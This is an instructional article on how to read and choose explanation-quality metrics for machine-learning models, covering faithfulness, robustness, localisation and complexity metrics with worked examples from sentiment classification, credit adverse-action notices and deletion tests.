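# How to read and use metrics of explanation quality

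## What an explanation-quality score is

Machine-learning models such as neural networks compute their outputs using millions of learned parameters, and people generally cannot tell from those parameters why a model gave a particular output. The field of explainable AI tries to explain such outputs. Its methods often produce different explanations for the same output, so researchers have proposed metrics that express the quality of an explanation as a number. Developers and auditors use these numbers to choose between methods and to decide how much to rely on an explanation.

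### Two explanations of one prediction

*ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a software library of the same name, includes a test of a sentiment classifier on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" Most readers would take this as a joke at the film's expense, but the classifier gave the label Positive a probability of 0.92. The researchers then applied several explanation methods to this output, including SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the words. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of the sentence. Both return one number per word, and a number above zero means the word pushed the classifier towards Positive.

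| Word | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 |

According to SHAP, the classifier chose Positive because of the word "great", but according to LIME, "great" counted against Positive and the main reason for that choice was "nap".

The library also scores the explanations. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's probability for Positive falls when the words an explanation marks as important are removed from the sentence, so higher is better. SHAP scored 0.41 and LIME scored 0.01. Sufficiency is how much the probability falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. SHAP scored 0.09 and LIME scored 0.53. Attanasio and colleagues concluded that SHAP was closer to the model's inner workings, and that the classifier reacts to "great" regardless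 of context.

This diagnosis is useful if the scores can be trusted. A third metric in the same test compared each explanation with the effect of deleting one word at a time. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored best on this metric, at 0.52, but had the worst comprehensiveness (0.00) and sufficiency (1.00) of the six methods. That sufficiency score can't be a real fall in probability, because the probability started at 0.92. The library drops words with negative numbers before it computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency. All seven of this method's numbers were negative, so no words remained to delete or keep, which probably explains both scores.

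Conflicts between explanations are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 of them had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

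### Terms

SHAP and LIME are explanation methods, procedures that produce an explanation of a model's output. Each column of numbers in the table above is an attribution, an explanation that gives every input feature (here, every word) a number for its importance to one output. A rationale selects features as important, such as the two occurrences of "great", without giving them numbers. Evaluators often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as a narrow problem within a broader category of explanations that includes rules, similar examples and counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output.

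A property is a quality that an explanation should have. The most prominent one is faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. To measure a property, someone has to translate its definition into a procedure that a computer can carry out. This translation is called an operationalisation, the procedure is a metric, and the number it returns is a score. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two operationalisations of faithfulness. In some papers, metrics are called "quality estimators", and "fidelity" usually means faithfulness.

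### Six families of metric

Quantus, an open-source Python library for evaluating explanations, sorts its metrics into six families, and much of the later literature uses this grouping. The table paraphrases the descriptions in *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

| Family | What its metrics test | Better score, as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Features with higher attributions should have more effect on the model's output. | Higher |
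| Robustness | The explanation should hardly change when the input changes slightly and the output stays about the same. | Lower |
| Localisation | High attributions should fall inside a region that people expect to matter, such as the outline of an object in a photograph. | Higher |
| Complexity | The explanation should rely on few features. | Lower |
| Randomisation | The explanation should deteriorate when someone scrambles the model's parameters or the data labels. | Higher |
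| Axiomatic | The explanation should obey a stated mathematical rule, for example that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and for a reference input. | Higher |

The directions in the last column have exceptions. In the complexity family, one common metric computes the entropy of the attribution, where lower is better, and another computes its Gini index, where higher is better.

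The families also differ in how much they involve the model. The entropy metric computes each attribution's share of the total size, p<sub>i</sub> = |φ<sub>i</sub>| / Σ<sub>j</sub>|φ<sub>j</sub>|, and returns −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>. For the rounded numbers in the film example, this gives 1.47 for SHAP and 1.63 for LIME, on a scale where seven equal attributions would give 1.95. By this metric the two explanations are of fairly similar quality, although they contradict each other. The formula does not include the model, and shuffling SHAP's seven numbers among the seven words would not change the score. A good complexity score is therefore not evidence that the explanation describes the model correctly, and a faithful explanation may well be too complex for its reader.

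### Why a score is not like test accuracy

An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with labels known to be correct. Grading explanations the same way would require the correct explanation of each output (the ground truth), but *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is generally missing for neural networks. An explanation-quality score therefore measures a proxy, which is how far the explanation has some property that researchers would expect of a good one.

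Some researchers try to fill the gap by asking people which features matter and comparing explanations with their answers, or by constructing artificial data in which the relevant features are known in advance. In their survey *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found that this is the most popular approach, with 119 publications. They nonetheless criticize human annotations, because a model may not reason as a person does. In the film example, an annotator would probably mark "nap" as the word that reveals the joke. An explanation that put all the weight on "great" would score badly against that annotation but could still correctly describe a classifier that misses the joke. Artificial data are better controlled, but Hedström and colleagues note that a model trained on them may have learned something other than what the designers put in.

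Hedström and colleagues hold that perfect knowledge of the model would supply the true explanation. But *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) argues that a decision generally has no single "true internal reason", because there is no unique mathematical way to define a feature's importance.

Even when we know everything about a model, the ranking of its factors can depend on what we mean by importance. In a hypothetical credit model from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default (a rescaled probability) by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A record of late payments independently raises the log-odds by 3. If we split the joint effect equally, each of the first two factors gets 2 and ranks below late payments. If we instead measure what correcting one factor would achieve, correcting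 either of the two lowers the log-odds by 4, so each ranks above late payments. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that, for attribution methods in general, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical rules one prefers.

Explanation-quality scores are also usually harder to interpret than accuracy. An accuracy of 90% means that nine predictions in ten were right. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few explanation metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so a reader can learn little from a comprehensiveness of 0.41 without comparing it with another score, such as that of a random explanation.

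A low score is also ambiguous. Most attributions are additive, meaning they describe an output as a sum of separate contributions, and the joint effect in the credit example does not fit that form. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) points out that no single faithfulness score can distinguish a poor explanation from a model that no additive explanation could have fitted.

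### From model to explanation to score

Hedström and colleagues write the route to a score as three steps, each of which uses the result of the one before:

1. The model f receives an input x and returns a prediction: f(x) = ŷ.
2. The explanation method Φ, with settings λ, receives the input, the model and the prediction, and returns an explanation: Φ(x, f, ŷ; λ) = ê.
3. The metric Ψ, with settings τ, evaluates that explanation and returns a score: Ψ(Φ, x, f, ŷ; τ) = q̂.

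Labels let anyone check how well the model performs in the first step, but there are no labels for the explanation produced in the second. As a result, nobody can verify the explanation or the score a metric gives it. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability.

A bad score may come from any of the three steps. LIME's 0.01 in the film example could mean that LIME misdescribed the classifier, which is how the researchers read it. It could also mean that the classifier reacts erratically to sentences with missing words, or that LIME needed more altered sentences to give a stable answer. The settings of a faithfulness metric, such as what replaces a removed feature, can also change the score.

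### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a metric is reliable if it gives consistent results despite changes that should not matter, and valid if it measures the property it is supposed to measure.

A metric's reliability can be tested without knowing the true explanation. According to Hedström and colleagues, it is enough to keep the explanation method and the metric fixed, make controlled changes to the input or the model, observe their effect on the prediction, and record how the scores change. Their MetaQuantus framework does this with both small and disruptive changes.

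Validity is harder to establish. The most direct check is what psychologists call criterion validity, the correlation between a metric and a reference standard. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper on automatic metrics for the quality of AI-written text, could use this check because human ratings were available as the standard. For the faithfulness of an explanation, the standard would have to be the true explanation, which is usually unknown. Other evidence is indirect, such as an argument that the metric's definition captures the concept, or a demonstration that scores fall when someone deliberately damages the explanation. These can expose a bad metric, but they do not establish that a metric is right.

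A metric can be reliable without measuring explanation quality. To check their own framework, Hedström and colleagues built a fake metric that returned the same scores whatever model, data or explanation it received. Its scores were perfectly consistent under small changes even though it measured nothing.

Conflicting scores are a more realistic reason to question a metric's validity. When the same researchers compared three explanation methods on an image classifier, one faithfulness metric ranked the Gradient method first and another ranked it last. Shanklin and colleagues think such metrics mostly define different quantities, because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify exactly how to read an explanation as a claim about the model. If they are right, the conflict doesn't necessarily mean that either metric is faulty, and a metric can be valid for one use of an explanation but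 unsuitable for another.

### The Quantus guidelines and the range of metrics

The developers of Quantus address many of these problems in the library's documentation. In Quantus' *User guidelines*, they describe metrics as "empirical interpretations" of qualities that researchers considered important, and warn that a metric may not measure what its authors intended. Their advice and disclaimers come down to the following:

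- Read the publication that introduced the metric, since its task and data may have been different.
- Find out how the settings influence the score, and adapt them to the application.
- Score a random explanation as a control.
- Consider the metric's assumptions; most perturbation-based metrics, for example, ignore nonlinear interactions between features.
- Make sure that the model is well trained and robust.
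- Never rely on a single metric.
- Expect the library's code to differ from the original authors' version, which they have not checked against it.
- Take into account the type of explanation, the task, the data and the user.
- Decide whether the explanation should be true to the model or to the data.

Quantus offers about 30 metrics, a small fraction of those that exist. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that proposed metrics or variants of them, more than 400 in total. They sorted these into 41 groups by similarity of method. Half of the groups draw on five publications or fewer, and eight draw on only one. Eighteen groups are for measuring faithfulness directly. Twenty-five can be applied to attributions, but the review found only two that had been used on natural-language explanations.

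The review also replaces the six families with seven properties. Three of these, fidelity, continuity and parsimony, correspond roughly to faithfulness, robustness and low complexity, so two evaluations can use different names for much the same test. Other properties, such as the time an explanation takes to compute, have no equivalent in Quantus. The review did not test the metrics against each other, and it found no consensus on which metric to use when.

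## Deciding what the score has to show and choosing a metric

Researchers have not agreed on which metric to use when, so evaluators have to work out for themselves what a score should show. The best first step, before computing anything, is to write down the claim the score has to support. A developer who suspects that a watermark caused an image classifier's mistake needs evidence that the output would change without the watermark. A doctor who checks a model's diagnosis may instead need evidence that the highlighted symptoms were enough for the model to reach it. Both would probably say they want a faithful explanation, but they need different tests.

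### Why "faithful" is not specific enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". For explanations that highlight parts of a text, they proposed that a highlight should match both how the model reached its decision and how people who see the highlight would assume it did.

Shanklin and colleagues add that we can check whether an explanation is accurate only if we know what it means, and neither a rationale nor an attribution has a fixed meaning. A reader can take a rationale to mean that the output depends on the selected features, or that those features are enough to produce it. An attribution has at least three readings: a prediction of how far the model's score will move when a feature changes, a ranking of the features, or a way of picking out the top few.

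### Four metrics and the claims they test

Four prominent faithfulness metrics correspond to four such readings. In the formulas, s(x) is the score, such as a probability, that the model gives the output in question, φ is an attribution, and R is a rationale. x<sub>R</sub> is the input with only the features in R, and x<sub>−R</sub> is the input without them.

| Metric | Formula | Better score | Claim it tests |
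|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | E<sub>I</sub>[(I·φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²] | Lower | The attributions predict how much the score falls when the input changes by I. |
| Faithfulness correlation | corr<sub>S</sub>(Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>, s(x) − s(x<sub>−S</sub>)) | Higher | Replacing a set of features S lowers the score more if their attributions add up to more. |
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(x<sub>R</sub>) | Lower | The selected features are enough to support the output. |
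| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(x<sub>−R</sub>) | Higher | The output depends on the selected features. |

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity. The evaluator draws changes I to the input from a chosen distribution, uses the attributions to predict how far each change lowers the score, and averages the squared errors. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defined the correlation metric, under the name faithfulness, using many sets S of features, all the same size. Multiplying every attribution by ten would not affect the correlation, so this metric tests only relative importance, while infidelity also tests whether the attributions have the right size. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for rationales in text.

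The choice of I determines which claim infidelity tests, and largely determines which explanation method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that if I is a tiny change to one feature, the best-scoring explanation is the model's gradient. If I sets one feature at a time to zero, the best-scoring explanation is the effect of each such change, known as occlusion. If I removes groups of features with certain probabilities, the best-scoring explanation consists of Shapley values, the game-theoretic quantities behind SHAP.

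Different metrics can also share a name. The Sufficiency metric in Quantus estimates how often other inputs with a similar explanation receive the same predicted label, and a higher score is better. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this version. In DeYoung and colleagues' metric of the same name, a lower score is better.

### A model with three features

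A small example shows how two of these claims can come apart. A model uses three features, A, B and C, and gives these scores when only some of them are present:

| Features present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

We want to explain the score of 0.9, and have two candidate rationales, {A} and {C}. Keeping only A lowers the score by 0.4, to 0.5, and keeping only C lowers it by 0.7, to 0.2, so {A} does better on sufficiency. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.1, because B and C together still produce 0.8. Removing C lowers it by 0.4, so {C} does better on comprehensiveness.

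Neither metric is wrong. A is the most useful feature on its own, but B and C can largely replace it, while nothing can fully replace C. {A} is the better choice for someone who wants to know what would have been enough for this output, and {C} is better for finding the single feature whose removal would affect the output most.

Attributions have the same problem. One reasonable attribution gives each feature the drop caused by removing it alone, which is 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C. Another uses Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. These are 0.28 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.28 for C. The table shows the scores for both attributions, first when removing one feature at a time and then when removing two.

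| Attribution | Infidelity, one removed | Infidelity, two removed | Correlation, one removed | Correlation, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing each feature alone | 0.000 | 0.073 | 1.00 | −0.94 |
| Shapley values | 0.017 | 0.022 | −0.19 | 0.50 |

The first attribution is perfect by definition when we remove one feature, but nearly the reverse of what we want when we remove two. So a claim such as "the attributions track the model's behaviour" is incomplete until we say which changes to the input we care about.

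The score in this example never falls when a feature is added, so these reversals don't require a model that behaves strangely. Shanklin and colleagues proved the same for a model with four features. They constructed three attributions of one output. One was best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) goes further and argues that one prediction can have several true explanations, such as its Shapley values and a minimal set of features that suffices for the prediction. If a score of 0.5 is enough for the prediction in our example, there are two such sets, {A} and {B, C}.

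### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues offer a framework for finding out where two metrics differ. They describe a faithfulness metric through three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model.
- The assessment is a rule for judging the model's response to each altered input, given the explanation.
- The aggregation combines these judgements into one score, usually by averaging them.

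Comprehensiveness uses one comparison, the input without the rationale, and the assessment is the fall in the model's score. Faithfulness correlation uses many comparisons, each with some features replaced. The assessment for each is the fall in the score and the total attribution of the replaced features, and the aggregation is the correlation between these two values across all the comparisons.

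The researchers rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how each one ranks explanations, which makes some differences between the metrics easy to see. A deletion curve, which plots the score as features are removed in order of claimed importance, can use the same assessment as comprehensiveness and differ only in its comparisons. The prediction gap on important features counts any change in the score, up or down. If removing a supposedly important feature raises the score, that counts for the explanation under this metric but against it under comprehensiveness.

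### Where the disagreement comes from

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why metrics for the same property could disagree. Researchers may have rival ideas of what the property is, as they do with fairness. They may share a general but incomplete idea and fill it in differently for different uses. Or they may try to measure exactly the same quantity but make different errors.

The researchers think that incomplete specification explains most of the differences among the metrics they studied. All eight compare an explanation with the same standard, the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. They differ in the claim attributed to the explanation and the inputs that claim covers. The researchers argue that measurement error explains these differences poorly because the rewritten formulas reproduce each metric exactly and still define different quantities. If this is right,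 there is no point in looking for one correct metric, and evaluators should instead justify their choice for a particular use.

There is reason to doubt parts of this argument, because the metrics share a standard partly as a result of the framework admitting only metrics that rely on the model's scores for chosen inputs. Someone who believes that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would use a different kind of test, which the framework would exclude, as it does tests that retrain the model. The eight metrics are therefore weak evidence about whether rival ideas of faithfulness exist more broadly, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of metric they examined.

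You also can't tell from an exact formula what its inventor was trying to measure. Two badly calibrated thermometers follow different formulas, but both are meant to measure temperature. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, could count as either specification or error depending on the setting. Their proof shows that metrics can reverse each other's rankings, but not how often incomplete specification causes the conflicts that people observe in practice.

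The practical advice still holds despite these objections. In the example with A, B and C, we know every score exactly, and {A} and {C} are still best on different metrics, so better measurement would not settle which one to report.

### A worked case: reasons for refusing credit

US credit law shows how much a concrete use can narrow the choice of metric. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes Regulation B's requirement that the reasons be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains.

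The official interpretation of the regulation, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.
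- It may also use the average of all applicants, or any method with substantially similar results to one of these two.

The notices have two main purposes. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and they wanted applicants to learn from the reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives a short residence in the area and a recent change of employment as examples of such reasons.

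Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to find the reasons when the lender uses a machine-learning model. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It works as follows:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related features, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor.
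3. Switch the factors one by one from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch changes the log-odds of default.
4. Average each factor's effect over all possible orders of switching. This is its Baseline Shapley value.
5. Give the factors with the largest values as the reasons.

The researchers illustrated this with a neural network and data on 50,000 simulated customers. The model declined anyone whose probability of default exceeded 0.25. One declined applicant had a probability of 0.294, compared with 0.016 for the reference profile. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the difference in log-odds, and recent credit inquiries for 36%.

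Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure Nair and colleagues use implies a faithfulness metric, though Nair and colleagues did not present it as one. For notices of a given length, choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is equivalent to maximising a form of faithfulness correlation. A notice scores well if the applicant's log-odds tend to fall most when a large share of the factors it names take on the reference's values. The remaining question is whether the law and its purposes support ranking notices this way.

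Shanklin and colleagues find good support for a reference close to the approval cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application when it could have approved it, one of the official example methods uses applicants near the cut-off, and applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of it. The procedure allows such a reference, but the illustration used the 75th percentile of each feature. In log-odds, the declined applicant was 3.24 above that reference but only 0.22 above the cut-off. To be approved, the applicant therefore had to make up only about 7% of the difference that the procedure divided among the factors.

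This does not fully settle the choice, since the regulator's other example uses the average of all applicants. Nair and colleagues also mention drawbacks of using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant as the reference. The lender estimates the approval boundary from data, so it is uncertain, and each applicant would have a different reference, which is harder to explain to customers.

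The question of how to treat joint effects remains. In the hypothetical credit model from the previous section, Shapley values split the joint effect equally between a short credit history and heavy use of credit. Both therefore rank below late payments, although correcting either one would help the applicant more than correcting those would. Suppose that credit inquiries independently add 2.5 to the log-odds. Inquiries then also rank above the two joint factors, which get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names only late payments and inquiries. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

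Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. For example, a penalty might apply when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to argue for it. They leave the assessment and aggregation for future work.

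*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large value for a group of credit-card features does not show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. It adds that Shapley values can sum exactly to the difference from the reference without showing that the reference was appropriate. A lender's explanation could therefore pass a check that the values add up and still give the wrong reason.

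The regulator's test of "substantially similar" results may not be easy to apply either. Both example methods compare an applicant's score on each factor with an average, which suits a scorecard that awards points for each factor separately. A model with joint effects has no separate score for each factor until someone decides how to divide those effects among the factors.

### Gaps between name and measurement in other families

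Metrics for other properties also measure something narrower than their names suggest. Bhatt and colleagues introduced the entropy metric for complexity because people cannot process much information at once, but it gives the best possible score, zero, to any explanation that puts all its weight on one feature. In the three-feature example, an explanation that puts everything on B would score a perfect 0, even though B has a worse sufficiency score than A and a worse comprehensiveness score than C. The Shapley values would score 1.09, almost the maximum of 1.10 for three features.

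Entropy measures how concentrated an explanation is. How easily a person understands it also depends on things entropy doesn't measure, such as whether its features mean anything to them.

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) defines localisation as the ability to highlight the regions that most influence the model's decision. In practice, though, evaluators usually check whether an explanation highlights the region that people expect to matter. As in the film example, the model may rely on something else. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an explanation that wrongly highlights the boat would get a better localisation score than a correct one.

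In lecture slides on explainable AI, Lee (2022) describes this as testing the model and the explanation jointly. The result is good only if the model uses the expected signals and the explanation identifies them, so a poor result may come from the model. Lee adds that such tests penalise a model that has found a new and legitimate signal. Localisation is therefore a sensible metric only if there is separate evidence that the model uses the object, for example if the designers built the task so that nothing else could help.

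Robustness metrics rest on the assumption that inputs which look alike to us are also alike to the model. Yeh and colleagues' version, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by up to a small distance r:

max<sub>‖y − x‖ ≤ r</sub> ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖

A method that returned the same attribution for every input would get a perfect score of zero by this formula, as Yeh and colleagues point out. The formula also doesn't account for whether the model's output changed. Bhatt and colleagues' version compares only nearby inputs that have the same output.

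Even that condition is not enough, because a model can get the same output from two similar inputs in different ways. Take a model that returns the larger of two numbers. It returns 1.00 for both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but the output comes from the first number in the first case and the second number in the second. A correct explanation has to change completely between these almost identical inputs. Poor robustness can therefore mean either that the explanation is unstable or that it correctly follows an abrupt change in how the model gets its result.

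### True to the model or true to the data

Evaluators also have to decide whether the explanation should describe the model or the world that the data came from. The Quantus guidelines illustrate this with a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. An explanation may correctly assign all the importance to that feature. After retraining, the model may use the other feature, and the explanation will change too. Someone comparing the two explanations might conclude that the method is unstable, even though it described both models correctly.

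To calculate Shapley values, we need to know what the model would return if only some of the features were known. The two versions of Shapley values differ in how they fill in the unknown features. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones, while the observational version uses values that are likely given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

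Suppose that x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The model returns 2x<sub>1</sub>, and after retraining it returns 2x<sub>2</sub>. For an input where both features are 1, each model returns 2, and the attributions are:

| Model | Interventional (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) | Observational (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) |
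|---|---|---|
| 2x<sub>1</sub> | 2.0, 0.0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| 2x<sub>2</sub> | 0.0, 2.0 | 0.9, 1.1 |

The interventional values are true to the model, and retraining reverses them. The observational values are true to the data and hardly change, but they give substantial credit to a feature that the model doesn't use.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features with both versions, and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. They recommend this version for applicants who want to know what would change the bank's decision.

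In another experiment they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. A biologist wants to know which genes matter for the disease and uses the model only to find them. They also found that a different kind of model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, reduced the need for the observational ranking.

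The loan result is not very surprising. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value equals the change in the output when we set that feature to its average, and the experiment measured almost exactly that. Any faithfulness metric that replaces features one by one with their averages will likewise tend to favour explanations that are true to the model. An evaluator who cares about the data should not use such a metric to choose between the two versions.

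Observational values can still be useful for auditing a model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and the observational values gave that feature some importance anyway because it correlates with the others. Such values could also reveal that a model indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic that its developers excluded. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

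### Why a poor model makes any score hard to read

The Quantus guidelines recommend checking that the model is well trained before evaluating explanations of it. An explanation can in principle describe a bad model's behaviour correctly, but if the model's outputs hardly respond to the input, or respond erratically, a perturbation-based metric gets little useful information from them.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show the problem. They computed comprehensiveness for several explanation methods and for random importance scores, averaging over different rationale lengths. The performance column gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

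| Task | Model performance | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings of clinical trials | 0.429 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 0.471 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.970 | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

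For the two weak models, all the methods are close to random. LIME scored 0.006 on the clinical trials but 0.437 with a good model, so the low score does not necessarily mean that LIME is a bad method. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that the methods differ only slightly when the model performs poorly.

However, model quality may not be the only cause, because the two weak models also had a simpler design and had to process much longer texts. On a set of commonsense questions, LIME scored 0.223 against 0.072 for random, even though the model's accuracy was only 0.487. Accuracy alone therefore does not reliably predict whether a metric can separate the methods.

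A model can be highly accurate and still get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The Quantus guidelines warn that localisation scores are then likely to behave unexpectedly, as with the boat classifier.

In some applications the model itself may be unsuitable for explanation. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model's predicted risk should change smoothly and should never fall when, for example, an applicant has more late payments. If the risk jumps at some threshold, a lender can approve one of two nearly identical applicants and decline the other. A faithful explanation would report this correctly, but Nair and colleagues think no lender could justify such a rule to the applicant.

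## How a faithfulness score is computed and what its settings change

Many faithfulness scores come from a deletion test. The evaluator removes features from the input, starting with those an attribution ranks most important, and records how the model's output changes. If the attribution correctly identifies the features that most affect the output, the output should fall quickly. Researchers often call this test pixel-flipping when the input is an image. Comprehensiveness is a similar score, but the evaluator removes all the important features at once.

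### The deletion test step by step

A typical test has six steps:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Divide the ranked features into groups.
3. Replace the features in the first group with a value that is supposed to carry no information, such as zero.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record its output, usually the probability of the class it originally predicted.
5. Replace the next group as well, run the model again, and continue to a chosen stopping point. The recorded outputs form the deletion curve.
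6. Reduce the curve to one number, usually the area under it.

In this example, an image has four features, and a model gives the class it predicts a probability of 0.9. Attribution P ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4, and attribution Q ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. The evaluator removes one feature at a time, setting it to zero in the first test and blurring it in the second.

| Replacement | Attribution | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Mean |
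|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| Zero | Q | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Blur | P | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Blur | Q | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

The area here is the mean output, and lower is better. P scores better with zeros and Q scores better with a blur, although the model and the attributions are the same in both tests. This could happen if feature 2 is a fine texture, which a blur destroys, and feature 1 is a large shape, which remains visible through a blur but not under a black patch.

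### Which direction is better

The same curve can produce scores that point in opposite directions. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, use the area over the curve, which measures how far the output falls below its original value. For L removal steps, they define it as

1/(L + 1) · Σ<sub>k=1…L</sub> [f(x<sup>(0)</sup>) − f(x<sup>(k)</sup>)]

and average it over all images, where x<sup>(k)</sup> is the image after k steps. A bigger fall now means a higher score. Evaluators can also remove the least important features first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible. In an insertion test, they start from a fully replaced input and restore the most important features first.

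| Score | Better |
|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve, most important first | Lower |
| Area over the curve, most important first | Higher |
| Area over the curve, least important first | Lower |
| Area under the insertion curve | Higher |
| Insertion area minus deletion area | Higher |
| Correlation between attributions and falls in the output | Higher |

It is easy to confuse which direction of a faithfulness score is better. For the area under the deletion curve, a lower score is better. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for documenting metrics and fills one in for this metric, but its example treats a higher score as better. It warns that a method could cheat its way to a "high" score, and that correlated features could make a good explanation's score "artificially low".

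### What each setting does

**Signs.** An attribution can contain negative numbers for features that count against the output. A signed ranking puts these last, whereas a ranking by absolute size may put them first. In the film example, LIME gave the second "great" −0.24 and "nap" 0.17. A signed deletion test would remove "nap" first and "great" last, but an unsigned one would start with "great", the word that SHAP ranks as most important.

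**Normalisation.** Evaluators often rescale attributions to compare different methods. The area under a deletion curve depends only on the order of the features, so rescaling that preserves this order leaves the area unchanged. But normalisation can change the order if the evaluator then ranks features by absolute value. For example, if three features have attributions of 4, 3 and −1, the third ranks last by absolute value. Subtracting the mean of 2 gives 2, 1 and −3, and the third feature then ranks first.

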